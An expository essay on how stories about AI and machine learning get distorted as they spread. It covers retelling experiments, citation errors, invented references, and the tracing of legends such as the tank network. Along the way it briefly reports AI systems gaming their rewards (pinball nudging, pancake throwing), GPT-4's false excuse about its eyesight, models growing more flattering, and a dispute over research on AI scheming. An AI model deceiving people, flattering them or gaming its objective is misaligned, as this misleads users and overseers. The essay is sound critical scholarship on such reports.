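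Several attempts to replicate Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments failed before Bergman and Roediger succeeded in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They gave people Bartlett's story "The War of the Ghosts", tested them after 15 minutes and after a week, and tested as many as they could find six months later. The participants forgot much of the story and distorted parts of it to make better sense of them. Fredkin relied on this kind of memory in his email about the tanks.

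*Bartlett revisited* compared the two methods using lists of words. People who recalled the same list repeatedly kept about as many words each time, but chains of people kept fewer and fewer. Words that were not on the list but were associated with it, as "sleep" is with "bed" and "dream", appeared at a steady rate, so they made up a growing share of what a chain passed on. The failed military test in the tank story may have arisen in a similar way, since listeners would expect one.

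In a series of five reproductions, people recalled the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a well-known urban legend, better than "The War of the Ghosts". They also recalled the legend better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall complain that many recent psychologists credit Bartlett with the view that remembering is always distorted, although he did not go that far.

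Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used pictures in their 1947 study of rumour. One person described a picture to somebody who had not seen it, who described it to a third person, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings. Allport and Postman named three changes:

- Levelling is the loss of detail, as when people who retell the husky and wolf story omit that the researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose.
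- Sharpening is the greater prominence of the few details that remain, as with GPT-4's excuse about its eyesight, which was a small part of a long test.
- Assimilation is change that fits a story to what people already expect, as when a routine adjustment at Facebook became an emergency shutdown.

The best-known picture in Allport and Postman's rumor study showed a white man holding a razor and talking to a black man. According to *Spreading Rumors*, a Macmillan textbook caption, the razor ended up in the black man's hand after several retellings. Other writers used the study as evidence about eyewitnesses. *Cite unseen* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1987) described how the literature on eyewitness testimony had distorted the study, and *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), by the same pair, returned to the subject. In a chain of retellings, almost everyone describes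 the picture from hearsay, so a mistake at the end is weak evidence of what a witness would remember.

Boon and Davies (1987), in *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, called the misreported version an "apocryphal study" and ran their own eyewitness experiment. They showed 107 students slides of a knifing on the London Underground. The man with the knife was always white, and the other man was black for half the students and white for the rest. After 45 minutes, the students who had seen a black man and a white man were less accurate about who held the knife, but only if they chose between two slides before writing their own account. The experiment partly supported the popular claim about eyewitnesses, which Allport and Postman had not shown.

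Laboratory chains mostly make stories shorter, whereas the tank story gained a vault, plywood tanks and a suspicious Pentagon. De Fleur (1962), in *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, noted that researchers had found two general patterns of change in rumours, only one of which consists of levelling, sharpening and assimilation. Participants in a chain usually hear a story once and repeat it to one listener soon afterwards, whereas a lecturer may tell a story for twenty years and have to answer audiences' questions about it. A chain that starts with a single story also cannot merge two, as people did with the stories of Thompson's tone detector and the evolved radio.

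### Which stories people pass on

Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, tested whether people prefer to repeat stories that provoke strong emotion, using disgust as their example. They first had 63 students at Duke University rate 112 urban legends. Students were more willing to pass on legends that they found interesting, plausible, disgusting or surprising. Interest had the largest effect, and plausibility had a slightly larger effect than disgust. A moral or practical lesson made no clear difference.

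Next, the researchers wrote mild, medium and strong versions of 12 legends. In one, a man finds a dead rat in his drink. In the mild version he notices the smell and doesn't drink, and in the strong one he swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read one version of every legend. They were more willing to pass on the strong versions than the mild ones, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, but no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones. They also rated the strong versions as less plausible.

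The stories students say they would repeat may differ from the ones people do repeat, so the researchers also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with rats or bodily fluids, raised a story's chance of appearing on another site by about 20 percent. Site owners may like disgusting stories more than most people do, which would inflate this result.

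Chip Heath described the work more strongly in Stanford Magazine's *legendary subjects*, saying that legends are selected "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons", though his own study had found that plausibility matters too. When later researchers had people pass disgusting and milder versions of legends along chains, the disgusting ones kept more of their content. Other features may matter less. In an experiment with 30 young adults, *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) found no significant differences between types of legend in what people chose to hear or pass on.

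The stories of the drone that kills its operator and the chatbots with a secret language provoke fear, not disgust. Heath and colleagues thought fear should work the same way as disgust but did not test it. Their finding about plausibility is at least as relevant to AI stories. Irpan, for example, repeated the story of the robot arm and the falling table partly because he found it believable.

### How often papers misstate their sources

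*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked a total of about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A quotation here means any claim that a paper attributes to a source, whether or not it appears in quotation marks. The review estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent had major errors, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, a paper cited "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

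They estimated that 5.3 percent were secondary quotations, which cite a work that only repeats the finding. Rogero's report did this when it cited DeepMind's article for the boat race instead of OpenAI's post. Many of the studies count these as errors, partly because readers can't find the original claim in the work cited.

The same researchers had published a much higher estimate, 25.4 percent, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015). The later estimate is lower because they changed how they calculated it. Many studies reported only how many references they had checked, but papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If 100 references contain 25 errors, the error rate is 25 percent per reference but 16 percent per quotation, because there are about 156 quotations. Recalculated per quotation, the older estimate fell to 17.0 percent. The researchers found no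 improvement in accuracy over 40 years.

Error rates vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. More prestigious journals had only slightly fewer errors. Stories about AI often spread through talks and blog posts, where many tellers give no source, so the medical figures can't be applied to them directly.

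### Copied references

People who never open a source can't notice that others have misreported it. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, used misprints to estimate how often people cite papers they haven't opened. It examined a physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same random slip in a four-digit number, so the 151 citers who repeated an earlier misprint had almost certainly copied someone else's reference. The change from sun to cloud similarly helps to show who copied the tank story from whom.

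If only the 45 had consulted the original, the share of readers would be 45 ÷ 196, or 23 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a model in which each new author finds the paper in someone else's list of references. The author reads the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the reference, and may introduce a new misprint either way. This gives

R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

where *D* is the number of different misprints, *T* the total number of misprints and *N* the number of citations. With the figures above, *R* is about 22 percent. A version that does not assume the process has settled into a steady pattern gives 17 percent, and the researchers summarise their estimate as about 20 percent.

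Copying a reference doesn't prove that someone has not read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that people with the original in front of them had little reason to copy. But an author may read a paper and later copy its page number from a colleague's list. If 50 of the 151 copiers had done that, the simple estimate of how many had read the paper would rise from 23 to 48 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury also counted anyone who had checked the reference in a reliable database as a reader, which inflates their figure. The misprints are therefore good evidence that copying is common, but they don't reliably show how many people read what they cite.

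### How citation creates authority

In 2009 Steven Greenberg mapped the citations behind a claim about a muscle disease to see how it had become accepted. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes his conclusion, which names three kinds of distortion. The first is citation bias, in which authors neglect papers that weaken the belief, much as the claim that Facebook shut down its bots in alarm returned in 2021 despite the corrections of 2017. The second is amplification by papers that contain no data on the question, like the many accounts of the tank story that lead back to Dreyfus. The third is invention, including "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone". The Bombay government's prediction that people would breed snakes became a story about cobra farms in a similar way.

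*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The researchers examined the references in 51 follow-up studies. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. The researchers themselves doubted the operation, and citation patterns can't show whether it works, because supporters of a true claim can also cite one another too much.

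*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) applied a similar analysis to much larger networks, tracing claims about irrigation's share of the world's food and water use. The network for water contained 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations. The study followed each citation path to its end and counted the paths that stopped at a document that gave no source or did not make the claim. It found little evidence for the irrigation figures.

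### Language models as retellers

People increasingly read research through language-model summaries, which can invent references and also describe real studies too broadly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested 4,900 summaries by ten models for this second problem. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many cases it covered, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". Gizmodo's headline *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* similarly generalised from a single run.

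Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and nobody has established why. Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original texts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with the simple request, produced 40 broad summaries, twice the number of broad abstracts.

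They also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, according to the paper, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, not a ratio of probabilities. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had been broad, for example, that odds ratio would mean 76 percent of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice the experts' share.

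The comparison has other limits. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some may have been. Doctors writing for doctors are probably more careful than press officers or headline writers. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Later comparisons are more favourable to the models but measure other things. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (2026), a small exploratory study, found that models and human annotators made comparable errors. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) found much the same for summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026), experts gave GPT-5 Deep Research an average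 of 8.06 for quality and human researchers 7.97, although the experts hardly agreed with one another. A summary can score well for clarity and completeness even if it changes a past-tense finding into a present-tense general claim.

Models may also rate broad statements too highly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones, more highly than experts or the public did.

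Hedging also seems to be becoming less common in papers about AI. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after language models came into common use. The frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The researchers consider this consistent with models removing hedges when they help with writing, but competition for places at conferences could have the same effect. People have also removed hedges without a model's help, as when Dreyfus dropped "the legend of" from the tank story.

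Some researchers have replaced the people in Bartlett's chains with language models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth between English and languages such as French and Thai. Longer chains distorted the texts more, and adding languages or models often did too. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 rounds of rewriting and then asked people to read either the original or the result. The researchers concluded that readers may not notice the changes and may even prefer the altered version. These chains are far longer than Allport and Postman's, but each model receives only the previous text and the same instruction. People who retell the tank story have often heard several versions, and they tell it for different reasons.

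## How to trace a machine learning story to its source

Someone who hears a story in a lecture has only the latest version and has to work backwards to find its source. People have done this for the tank story, the cobra bounty and several older tales about computers, and their methods are similar enough to describe as one procedure.

### The procedure

1. Collect as many versions as possible and date each one. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* drew on Google Books, Google Scholar and programmers' forums, and arranged the results by decade. If a version is older than the supposed event, the event can't be the story's origin.
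2. Compare the details. A detail that appears in otherwise different versions probably comes from an early source. An odd phrase that appears in only two suggests copying.
3. Follow each citation until the chain ends, and read the cited passage. One document cited a 1996 textbook, *Building Neural Networks*, for the tank story. Readers who searched the book found no such story, only an aircraft recogniser that had learned to find the darkest part of the picture.
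4. Search in the vocabulary of the time. Writers in the 1950s used "electronic brain" and "mechanical translation", and retailers spoke of "affinities" between products before "data mining" became common. The period has to be right too, as Kaufman's mistake about dates in *Detecting Tanks* shows.
5. Look in technical reports, theses, newsletters and archives, as historians did for the cobra bounty. Printed discussions after lectures are also useful, because people say things there that they would not put in a paper.
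6. Ask participants, separately if possible, and before showing them the popular version, which could influence their memories.
7. Run the original code or reanalyse the original data if they survive. A rerun can show that a program behaves as described, though not always that it did so on the occasion in the story.
8. Grade each claim in the story separately. "Established", "probable", "unsupported" and "contradicted" are enough for most purposes. "Unsupported" means that nobody has found evidence for the claim, and "contradicted" that there is evidence against it.

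The steps that take the least effort come first, but investigators usually have to repeat earlier ones. For example, a participant may name a project or a year that makes a new archive search worthwhile.

### The whisky and the rotten meat

In a popular story about machine translation, a computer translates "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and returns a line about vodka and rotten meat. John Hutchins, a historian of the field, traced the story back through its printed versions. The table is based on Hutchins (1995), *"The whisky was invisible", or Persistent myths of MT*.

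| Year | Where it appeared | The mistranslation | How the teller presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Press release for a translation program | "The whisky is strong, but the meat is rotten" | A failing of word-for-word systems |
| 1984 | Elaine Rich's textbook on AI | "The vodka is good but the meat is rotten" | A classic example |
| 1977 | Isidore Pinchuk's book on translation | "The ghost is a volunteer but the meat is tender" | Probably apocryphal, and from German |
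| 1962 | *Harper's Magazine* | "The liquor is holding out all right, but the meat has spoiled" | A real test |
| 1958 | A. G. Readett's report of a lecture | "the whisky is agreeable but the meat has gone bad" | Under the heading "Apocryphal" |
| 1956 | E. H. Ullrich, speaking after a lecture | "the ghost wills but the meat is feeble" | An amusing bad translation |

Hutchins thought many later versions came from the one in *Harper's*, which has enough detail to check. The magazine's writer had heard it from an architect, who attributed it to President Eisenhower's interpreter, Colonel Vernon Walters. In this version, engineers gave a machine 1,500 words of Basic English, a simplified form of the language, with their Russian equivalents.

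Hutchins found no evidence that such a system existed in the early 1960s. American researchers wanted to translate technical and military documents from Russian, not into it, and had no reason to limit a system to Basic English. The output was also suspicious, because a crude dictionary might turn "flesh" into "meat" and conceivably "spirit" into "liquor", but it would not turn "weak" into "spoiled". A person making a joke would choose "spoiled" because it suits meat.

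The dates are even stronger evidence. Readett had printed the story four years before *Harper's*, so no machine of the early 1960s could have started it. Two years before Readett, Ullrich had complained at a meeting of electrical engineers that people underestimated the difficulty of translation. He suggested that popular newspapers could print machine translations for entertainment, and gave the line about the ghost as an example. Andrew Booth, a pioneer of machine translation, had given both the lecture that Ullrich was discussing and the one that Readett reported.

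Hutchins wrote that Ullrich "may have been the unwitting originator". This is the weakest link in the trace, because Ullrich's line doesn't mention whisky or Russian, and no version is known from the 22 months between his remark and Readett's report. Ullrich may also have been repeating an older joke. His line reads like a bad translation of the German Bible verse, since *Geist* means both "spirit" and "ghost" and *Fleisch* both "flesh" and "meat". Hutchins then concluded more firmly that a joke by journalists about human translators had become evidence against computers, but the remark he quotes does not attribute the line to journalists.

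The earliest known record of a story shows only that the story is at least that old. A reader on Skeptics Stack Exchange raised this problem about the cartoon of the giant Soviet nail, which may have exaggerated a real case.

Hutchins also traced a companion story, in which "Out of sight, out of mind" comes back from translation as "Invisible idiot". In 1963, Booth called it old and probably apocryphal. Margaret Masterman, another pioneer, used to say that the mistranslation often appeared in beginners' Chinese textbooks, as a warning against careless use of character dictionaries. Hutchins did not name a textbook, so finding one would be the next step.

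In 2007, twelve years after Hutchins's article, Snopes' *Quality is the First Occupation* still described the origin of both stories as unknown. Snopes also quotes a version from a 1979 collection by Paul Lee Tan that matches Readett's almost word for word, including the "agreeable" whisky. Tan must have used Readett's text or one related to it, but the passage Snopes quotes lacks Readett's heading, "Apocryphal".

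The claim that an early computer produced the line is therefore apocryphal, and Ullrich's remark is a plausible but unproven origin. In 2003 Hutchins added that anyone could by then get similarly absurd translations from online services, but that this did not make the old attributions true. Real mistakes had been available all along, such as one system's translation of the French for "children and pregnant women" as "pregnant children and women".

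### Beer and nappies

The Register's *The parable of the beer and diapers* (2006) gives the usual version of a story that teachers use to explain data mining, the use of programs to search for patterns nobody has thought of. In the story, Wal-Mart discovered that young men who bought nappies on Friday afternoons also tended to buy beer, so it moved the beer next to the nappies, and beer sales rose.

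Rao (1998), in the Forbes article *Birth of a legend*, found versions of the story about Wal-Mart, Thrifty PayLess and an unnamed grocery chain, and traced them to Thomas Blischok, a consultant who had studied sales at the Osco Drug chain for the computer company NCR. Tech Monitor, which admitted it had told the story itself, reported that Blischok had mentioned the pattern in a speech.

Blischok said in 2002 that his team had examined 1.2 million shopping baskets from 25 stores and found that people bought beer and nappies together between 5 and 7 p.m. But ITBusiness.ca's *Are beer and diapers on your shopping list this week?* reports that Osco never moved the two products to the same aisle. Instead, the chain rearranged its shelves and dropped about 5,000 slow-selling products, and customers thought the selection had grown.

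Lounette Dyer, who knew some of the people who wrote the team's database queries, doubted that the pattern was even in the data. *Origin of "diapers and beer"* (Fawcett, 2000) passes on a message in which Dyer wrote that Blischok needed a snappy example for NCR's marketing and "dreamed up" this one. To the best of Dyer's knowledge, none of the data the team analysed supported it.

Ronny Kohavi, a data mining researcher, then found a better witness, Karen Heath, who had run the queries. She had been looking for products that people bought with baby items, because baby items were profitable. She told Kohavi the pattern was interesting but she didn't think it was significant. The analyst Mark Madsen also traced the story to Heath, according to TDWI's *Beer and Diapers* (2016). She had emailed the result to a colleague, and someone at Teradata, NCR's database business, spread it, though nobody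 on the team remembers who.

Heath's account deserves more weight than Dyer's because she did the work and played down her own discovery. Her doubt about significance also matters, because a query that only counts baskets containing both products can seem to find a pattern when there is none. Suppose 10 percent of baskets contain beer and 5 percent contain nappies. If the two are unrelated, 0.5 percent of baskets, or 6,000 out of 1.2 million, will still contain both.

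| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A team searched a retailer's records for products that people bought together | Blischok, Heath and Dyer agree | Established |
| Beer and nappies came up in the search | Blischok and Heath reported it, but Dyer doubted it | Probable |
| The buyers were young fathers | Nobody reported checking age or sex | Unsupported |
| The shop moved the beer and sold more | Blischok's account of Osco | Contradicted |
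| The shop was Wal-Mart | Rao's trace to Osco | Misattributed |

A story with these grades is exaggerated rather than apocryphal. Calling it "true" or "false" would hide that its least supported parts are the ones that make it a good story.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose that half of 1,000 stories are true, and that a careful search would find a primary source for 80 percent of the true stories and none of the false ones. The search would leave 600 stories without a source, of which 100 are true. A story's probability of being true therefore falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent if the search finds no source for it.

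The general formula is

probability after a failed search = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

where *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find a source if the story were true. A failed search is weak evidence when *d* is small. Because researchers seldom write up absurd bugs, a search might find a source for only 10 percent of true stories about them. A failure would then lower even odds only to 47 percent. For this reason, the lack of a paper about the Roomba that drove backwards says very little about whether it existed.

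Secrecy and lost records have a similar effect. If half of the 500 true events left only records that are now classified or destroyed, the search can find sources for 200 of the other 250, or 80 percent. Of the 800 stories left without a source, 300 are true, or about 38 percent.

More searching also helps less when half the records are out of reach. A second, equally thorough search using different methods would reduce the 17 percent to about 4 percent, but it would only reduce the 38 percent to 34. A second search of the same databases would add almost nothing in either case. This matters for the tank story because some Army reports are classified.

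Investigators rarely know *d*. Running the same search on stories already known to be true would give too high an estimate, because famous true stories are easier to find than obscure ones. The calculation also assumes that the investigator would recognise the source. If the true event involved lorries and a different army, for example, a search for tanks would miss it.

### Asking a whole field at once

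A story is easier to trace while its witnesses are alive and remember the details. For their 2018 anthology, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues asked a whole research community for accounts and published them with the witnesses as co-authors, about 50 people in all. They grouped the anecdotes by type, such as badly chosen scores, bugs that evolution exposed, and solutions better than the researchers had expected.

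This gives sceptics a named person to question about each story, and gives later writers a source to cite other than one another. It can also fill gaps in the original papers, as it did for Sims's falling creatures.

An anthology still has the weaknesses of testimony, because contributors describe their own work, sometimes decades later, and not always with a video or surviving code. The editors also depended on who answered the call, so people who had died, left the field or found their failure too embarrassing are missing. The anecdotes were included because they are surprising, and nobody counted the evolutionary runs in which nothing odd happened, so readers can't use the anthology to estimate how common such failures are. Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection has the same limit.

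### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing happens when sources seem to confirm one another but got the claim from the same place. ITBusiness.ca and The Register both report that Osco left its beer where it was, but both rely on Blischok. Tech Monitor's report relies on Forbes. An investigator should therefore count the independent witnesses to a story.

A story can change the data later used to check it. Madsen tested the beer and nappies pattern at several retailers and found a connection at some and none at others. In 1997 he found a chain where the correlation was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Staff told him they had read in a trade magazine that beer and nappies sold together, so they had put them side by side in every store. Data from a shop whose managers knew the story could therefore not confirm it.

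### References that language models invent

Some citations now lead nowhere because a language model made them up. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to papers that don't exist from citations that get a real paper's details wrong. Wrong details can send an investigator to the wrong person. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a citation to a real paper on computing education that gave the right title and conference but credited the paper to prominent researchers who had not written it.

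The largest estimate of invented references comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The study measured how many cited titles could not be found in scholarly databases before language models came into wide use, and treated the later increase as invented, without judging references case by case. It estimated 146,932 invented references in four large archives in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers had only a few such references among many real ones.

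Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, for individual invented references. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

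Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references for the same archive in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology. An invented paper would often have none. Topaz and colleagues also could not determine how many cases they had missed, or whether a language model had caused each one, so their count is best read as a minimum. The figure from Zhao and colleagues is a statistical estimate that depends on the baseline.

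Smaller audits found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and most of those papers were from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three invented references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 at the same conference in 2026.

Publication doesn't reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the references they could not match remained in the published versions. To avoid false alarms, they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. That is sensible for a cautious estimate, but an invented reference that several people had copied could pass this test. An investigator should therefore find the document itself,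 because a citation count doesn't prove that it exists.

The newest models have largely stopped inventing references. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), reports a Stanford study that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts from earlier papers about 50 known quirks. But published papers still contain older invented references. Topaz's team told Lin, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026), that nobody had corrected or retracted 98.4 percent of the affected papers.

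### Searching with AI tools

AI search tools can speed up a trace by suggesting what people called a technique in 1960, reading newspapers in languages the investigator doesn't know, and comparing dozens of versions for shared wording. A person can then check the leads these tools produce.

Language models are less reliable for deciding which source came first. Zhao and colleagues found that papers containing unmatched references also favoured prominent authors among their real references, probably because models had suggested some of those too. A tool with this preference would easily find Minsky's and Dreyfus's versions of the tank story, but might miss an unknown speaker's remark after a lecture, such as the one where Hutchins found the story of the ghost and the meat. A tool may also give a confident answer based on ten articles that copied one another, without showing that they had a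 single source.

The wording of the question also matters, because the Stanford study found that models had become more likely to agree with users. Asking which year the Army's tank network failed assumes that it failed, and the tool may supply a year even if it didn't. It is safer to ask for the earliest known record of the story, with a page number, and then read that page.

The final check of the references should come after the last edit. Topaz began his audit because of his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent things, had checked every reference. A journal editor then questioned one, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added and his checks had missed.

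## What standard of sourcing cautionary stories should meet

A writer who has searched for a story's source and not found it still has to decide whether to tell the story. Three people who retold or investigated the tank story made different decisions, all for good reasons. The best decision depends partly on whether the writer wants to explain an idea, persuade people to act, or prove that something can happen.

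### Whether to tell a doubtful story

Neil Fraser thought that the truth of the tank story didn't matter because the lesson was sound. This is a good defence when the story is used to explain an idea. Listeners can check the reasoning about the tanks without believing in the Pentagon's photographs, just as they can learn from the fable of the tortoise and the hare without believing the race happened. They will also probably remember the story longer than a definition of dataset bias.

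But Fraser also used the story to illustrate a claim that trained networks with more than a few dozen neurons are "virtually impossible to analyze and understand", and added that investors were wary of trusting such networks with their money. An invented event can't support a claim about real networks. The claim has also become less plausible, since Dietterich's team used a saliency map to find the bubbles in its insect pictures. And if the truth didn't matter, teachers could introduce the story as invented without losing anything. Few do, presumably because an expensive military failure impresses an audience more if it happened.

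Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story with a warning that it "might or might not be fact", and he admitted in print that he had never found the source. Fredkin later emailed him with the best lead anyone has on the story's origin. This is the best argument for repeating a doubtful story with a warning, because Fredkin might never have written if everyone had dropped it.

Warnings that a story may be untrue tend to disappear as people retell it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes 22 tellings from 1992 to 2017, and only eight include any hint of doubt. Some of the other 14 are short excerpts, so the count may miss a few warnings, but Dreyfus and the textbook by Null and Lobur certainly left out doubts that earlier versions had included.

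A warning also has to change with the evidence. "Might or might not" was fair in 2008, but after years of failed searches "probably never happened" is fairer. Even with an accurate warning, a doubtful story can't serve as an existence proof. A story with a 20 percent chance of being true can give at most 20 percent confidence that such a thing has happened, while one documented case is enough to prove it.

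Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk, and that a legend gives listeners no idea how common or serious dataset bias is. Researchers who build diagnostic tools also can't test them on a legend. He fears that the story makes people complacent, because it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are obvious and funny. Modern networks, he points out, can work perfectly in ordinary use and fail only on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them.

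Nobody seems to have measured whether the story makes people complacent. A lecturer could find out by telling one class the legend and another a documented case, then asking both classes how often such failures happen and how they would notice one. The medical studies support Branwen's point about visibility, since the pneumonia and skin cancer networks gave plausible answers while relying partly on the wrong clues.

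Branwen's case is strongest for people who want to persuade others or prove something, because both need a real event. It is weaker for teachers who only want to explain an idea, but they lose little by using a real example. The one good reason to keep telling the tank story is to give an example of a legend, as Branwen does in his essay.

### Checking the replacements

Writers can replace apocryphal stories with real ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence about AI risks for governments, describes a case that teaches nearly the same lesson as the tank story. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. Further tests with the coin in its usual position would not have revealed the problem, just as the photographs in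 the vault did not reveal the problem with the Army's network.

Replacements need checking too. Branwen's essay ends with a long list of alternatives to the tank story, and their origins vary widely.

| Case from Branwen's list | What happened | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball program | It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch | Published experiment with a video |
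| Hide-and-seek programs | The seekers jumped on boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter | Published experiment |
| Text generator | Its makers accidentally reversed the reward overnight, and it learned to write obscenities | Published paper by the people responsible |
| Pancake-cooking robot arm, in simulation | Rewarded for every moment the pancake was off the floor, it threw the pancake as high as it could | One named person's account |
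| Evolved image classifier | It worked out the labels from where the images sat on the hard drive | Link to an internet forum |

The list also includes the Roomba that drove backwards, sourced to a post, and the Mars planner that killed two thirds of its crew, sourced to a commenter's username. So a teacher who followed Branwen's advice and picked an entry at random could replace one undocumented story with another.

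### What lists and databases require

Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind keep a public list of specification gaming examples, with links to sources. But most readers probably don't follow the links, so they can't tell an entry based on a paper from one like the Roomba story. An extra column labelling each source, for example as "published experiment" or "second-hand account", would fix this with little work.

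The editors of the AI Incident Database catalogue harmful events involving AI and attach press articles or other documents, called reports, to each one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts its size at more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. According to the database's own history, the people who collected the early incidents left out hypothetical, academic or harmless results.

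The AI Incident Database includes the tank story in an entry titled *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The entry calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but dates it to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not an estimate. That date does appear in Branwen's essay, but it is the date of a comment by Thom Blake, who had failed to track the story down and thought it was probably apocryphal.

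The entry has three reports, none of which documents the event. One is a copy of Branwen's essay. Another, from 2016, covers a conference talk about a simulation that shared out food, water and electricity among three astronauts, which sounds like the Mars story. The third lists entries that the editors had reconsidered. Software also sorted the entry into a category for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, so a researcher counting such cases would include a network that only learned to recognise the weather, even in the legend.

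AI Incident Database (2022) lists six incidents that the database's editors had downgraded to "issues", their term for a possible harm that has not yet happened. One was a set of Christmas carols written by a neural network, which they removed because it "was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous". They also named the tank story as a candidate for downgrading because it might be apocryphal, but the database still listed it as an incident in 2026.

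The database's current rules would probably exclude the tank story, which has no agreed date or setting. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. At least one source must clearly support the date, system, mechanism and harm, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. OpenAI's CoastRunners boat, which is also in the database, has a good source but would fail the harm requirement because its going round in circles hurt nobody.

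The guide also tells editors to write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where appropriate, because the database records allegations without judging whether each one is true. This is sensible for a small team handling thousands of reports, but it means that the number of incidents is a count of allegations, and an incident with ten reports may still have only one witness. Atherton and McGregor prevent some double counting by having editors add later articles about the same event to the existing entry. They could also ask editors to record how many of those articles contain independent information.

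Computing textbooks don't seem to have any comparable rules. Null and Lobur's version of the tank story lasted into a third edition.

### The dispute over anecdotes about scheming

Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They argued that the evidence for scheming was often anecdotal, that many studies lacked control conditions and a clear theory of what they were testing, and that researchers described their results in exaggerated terms.

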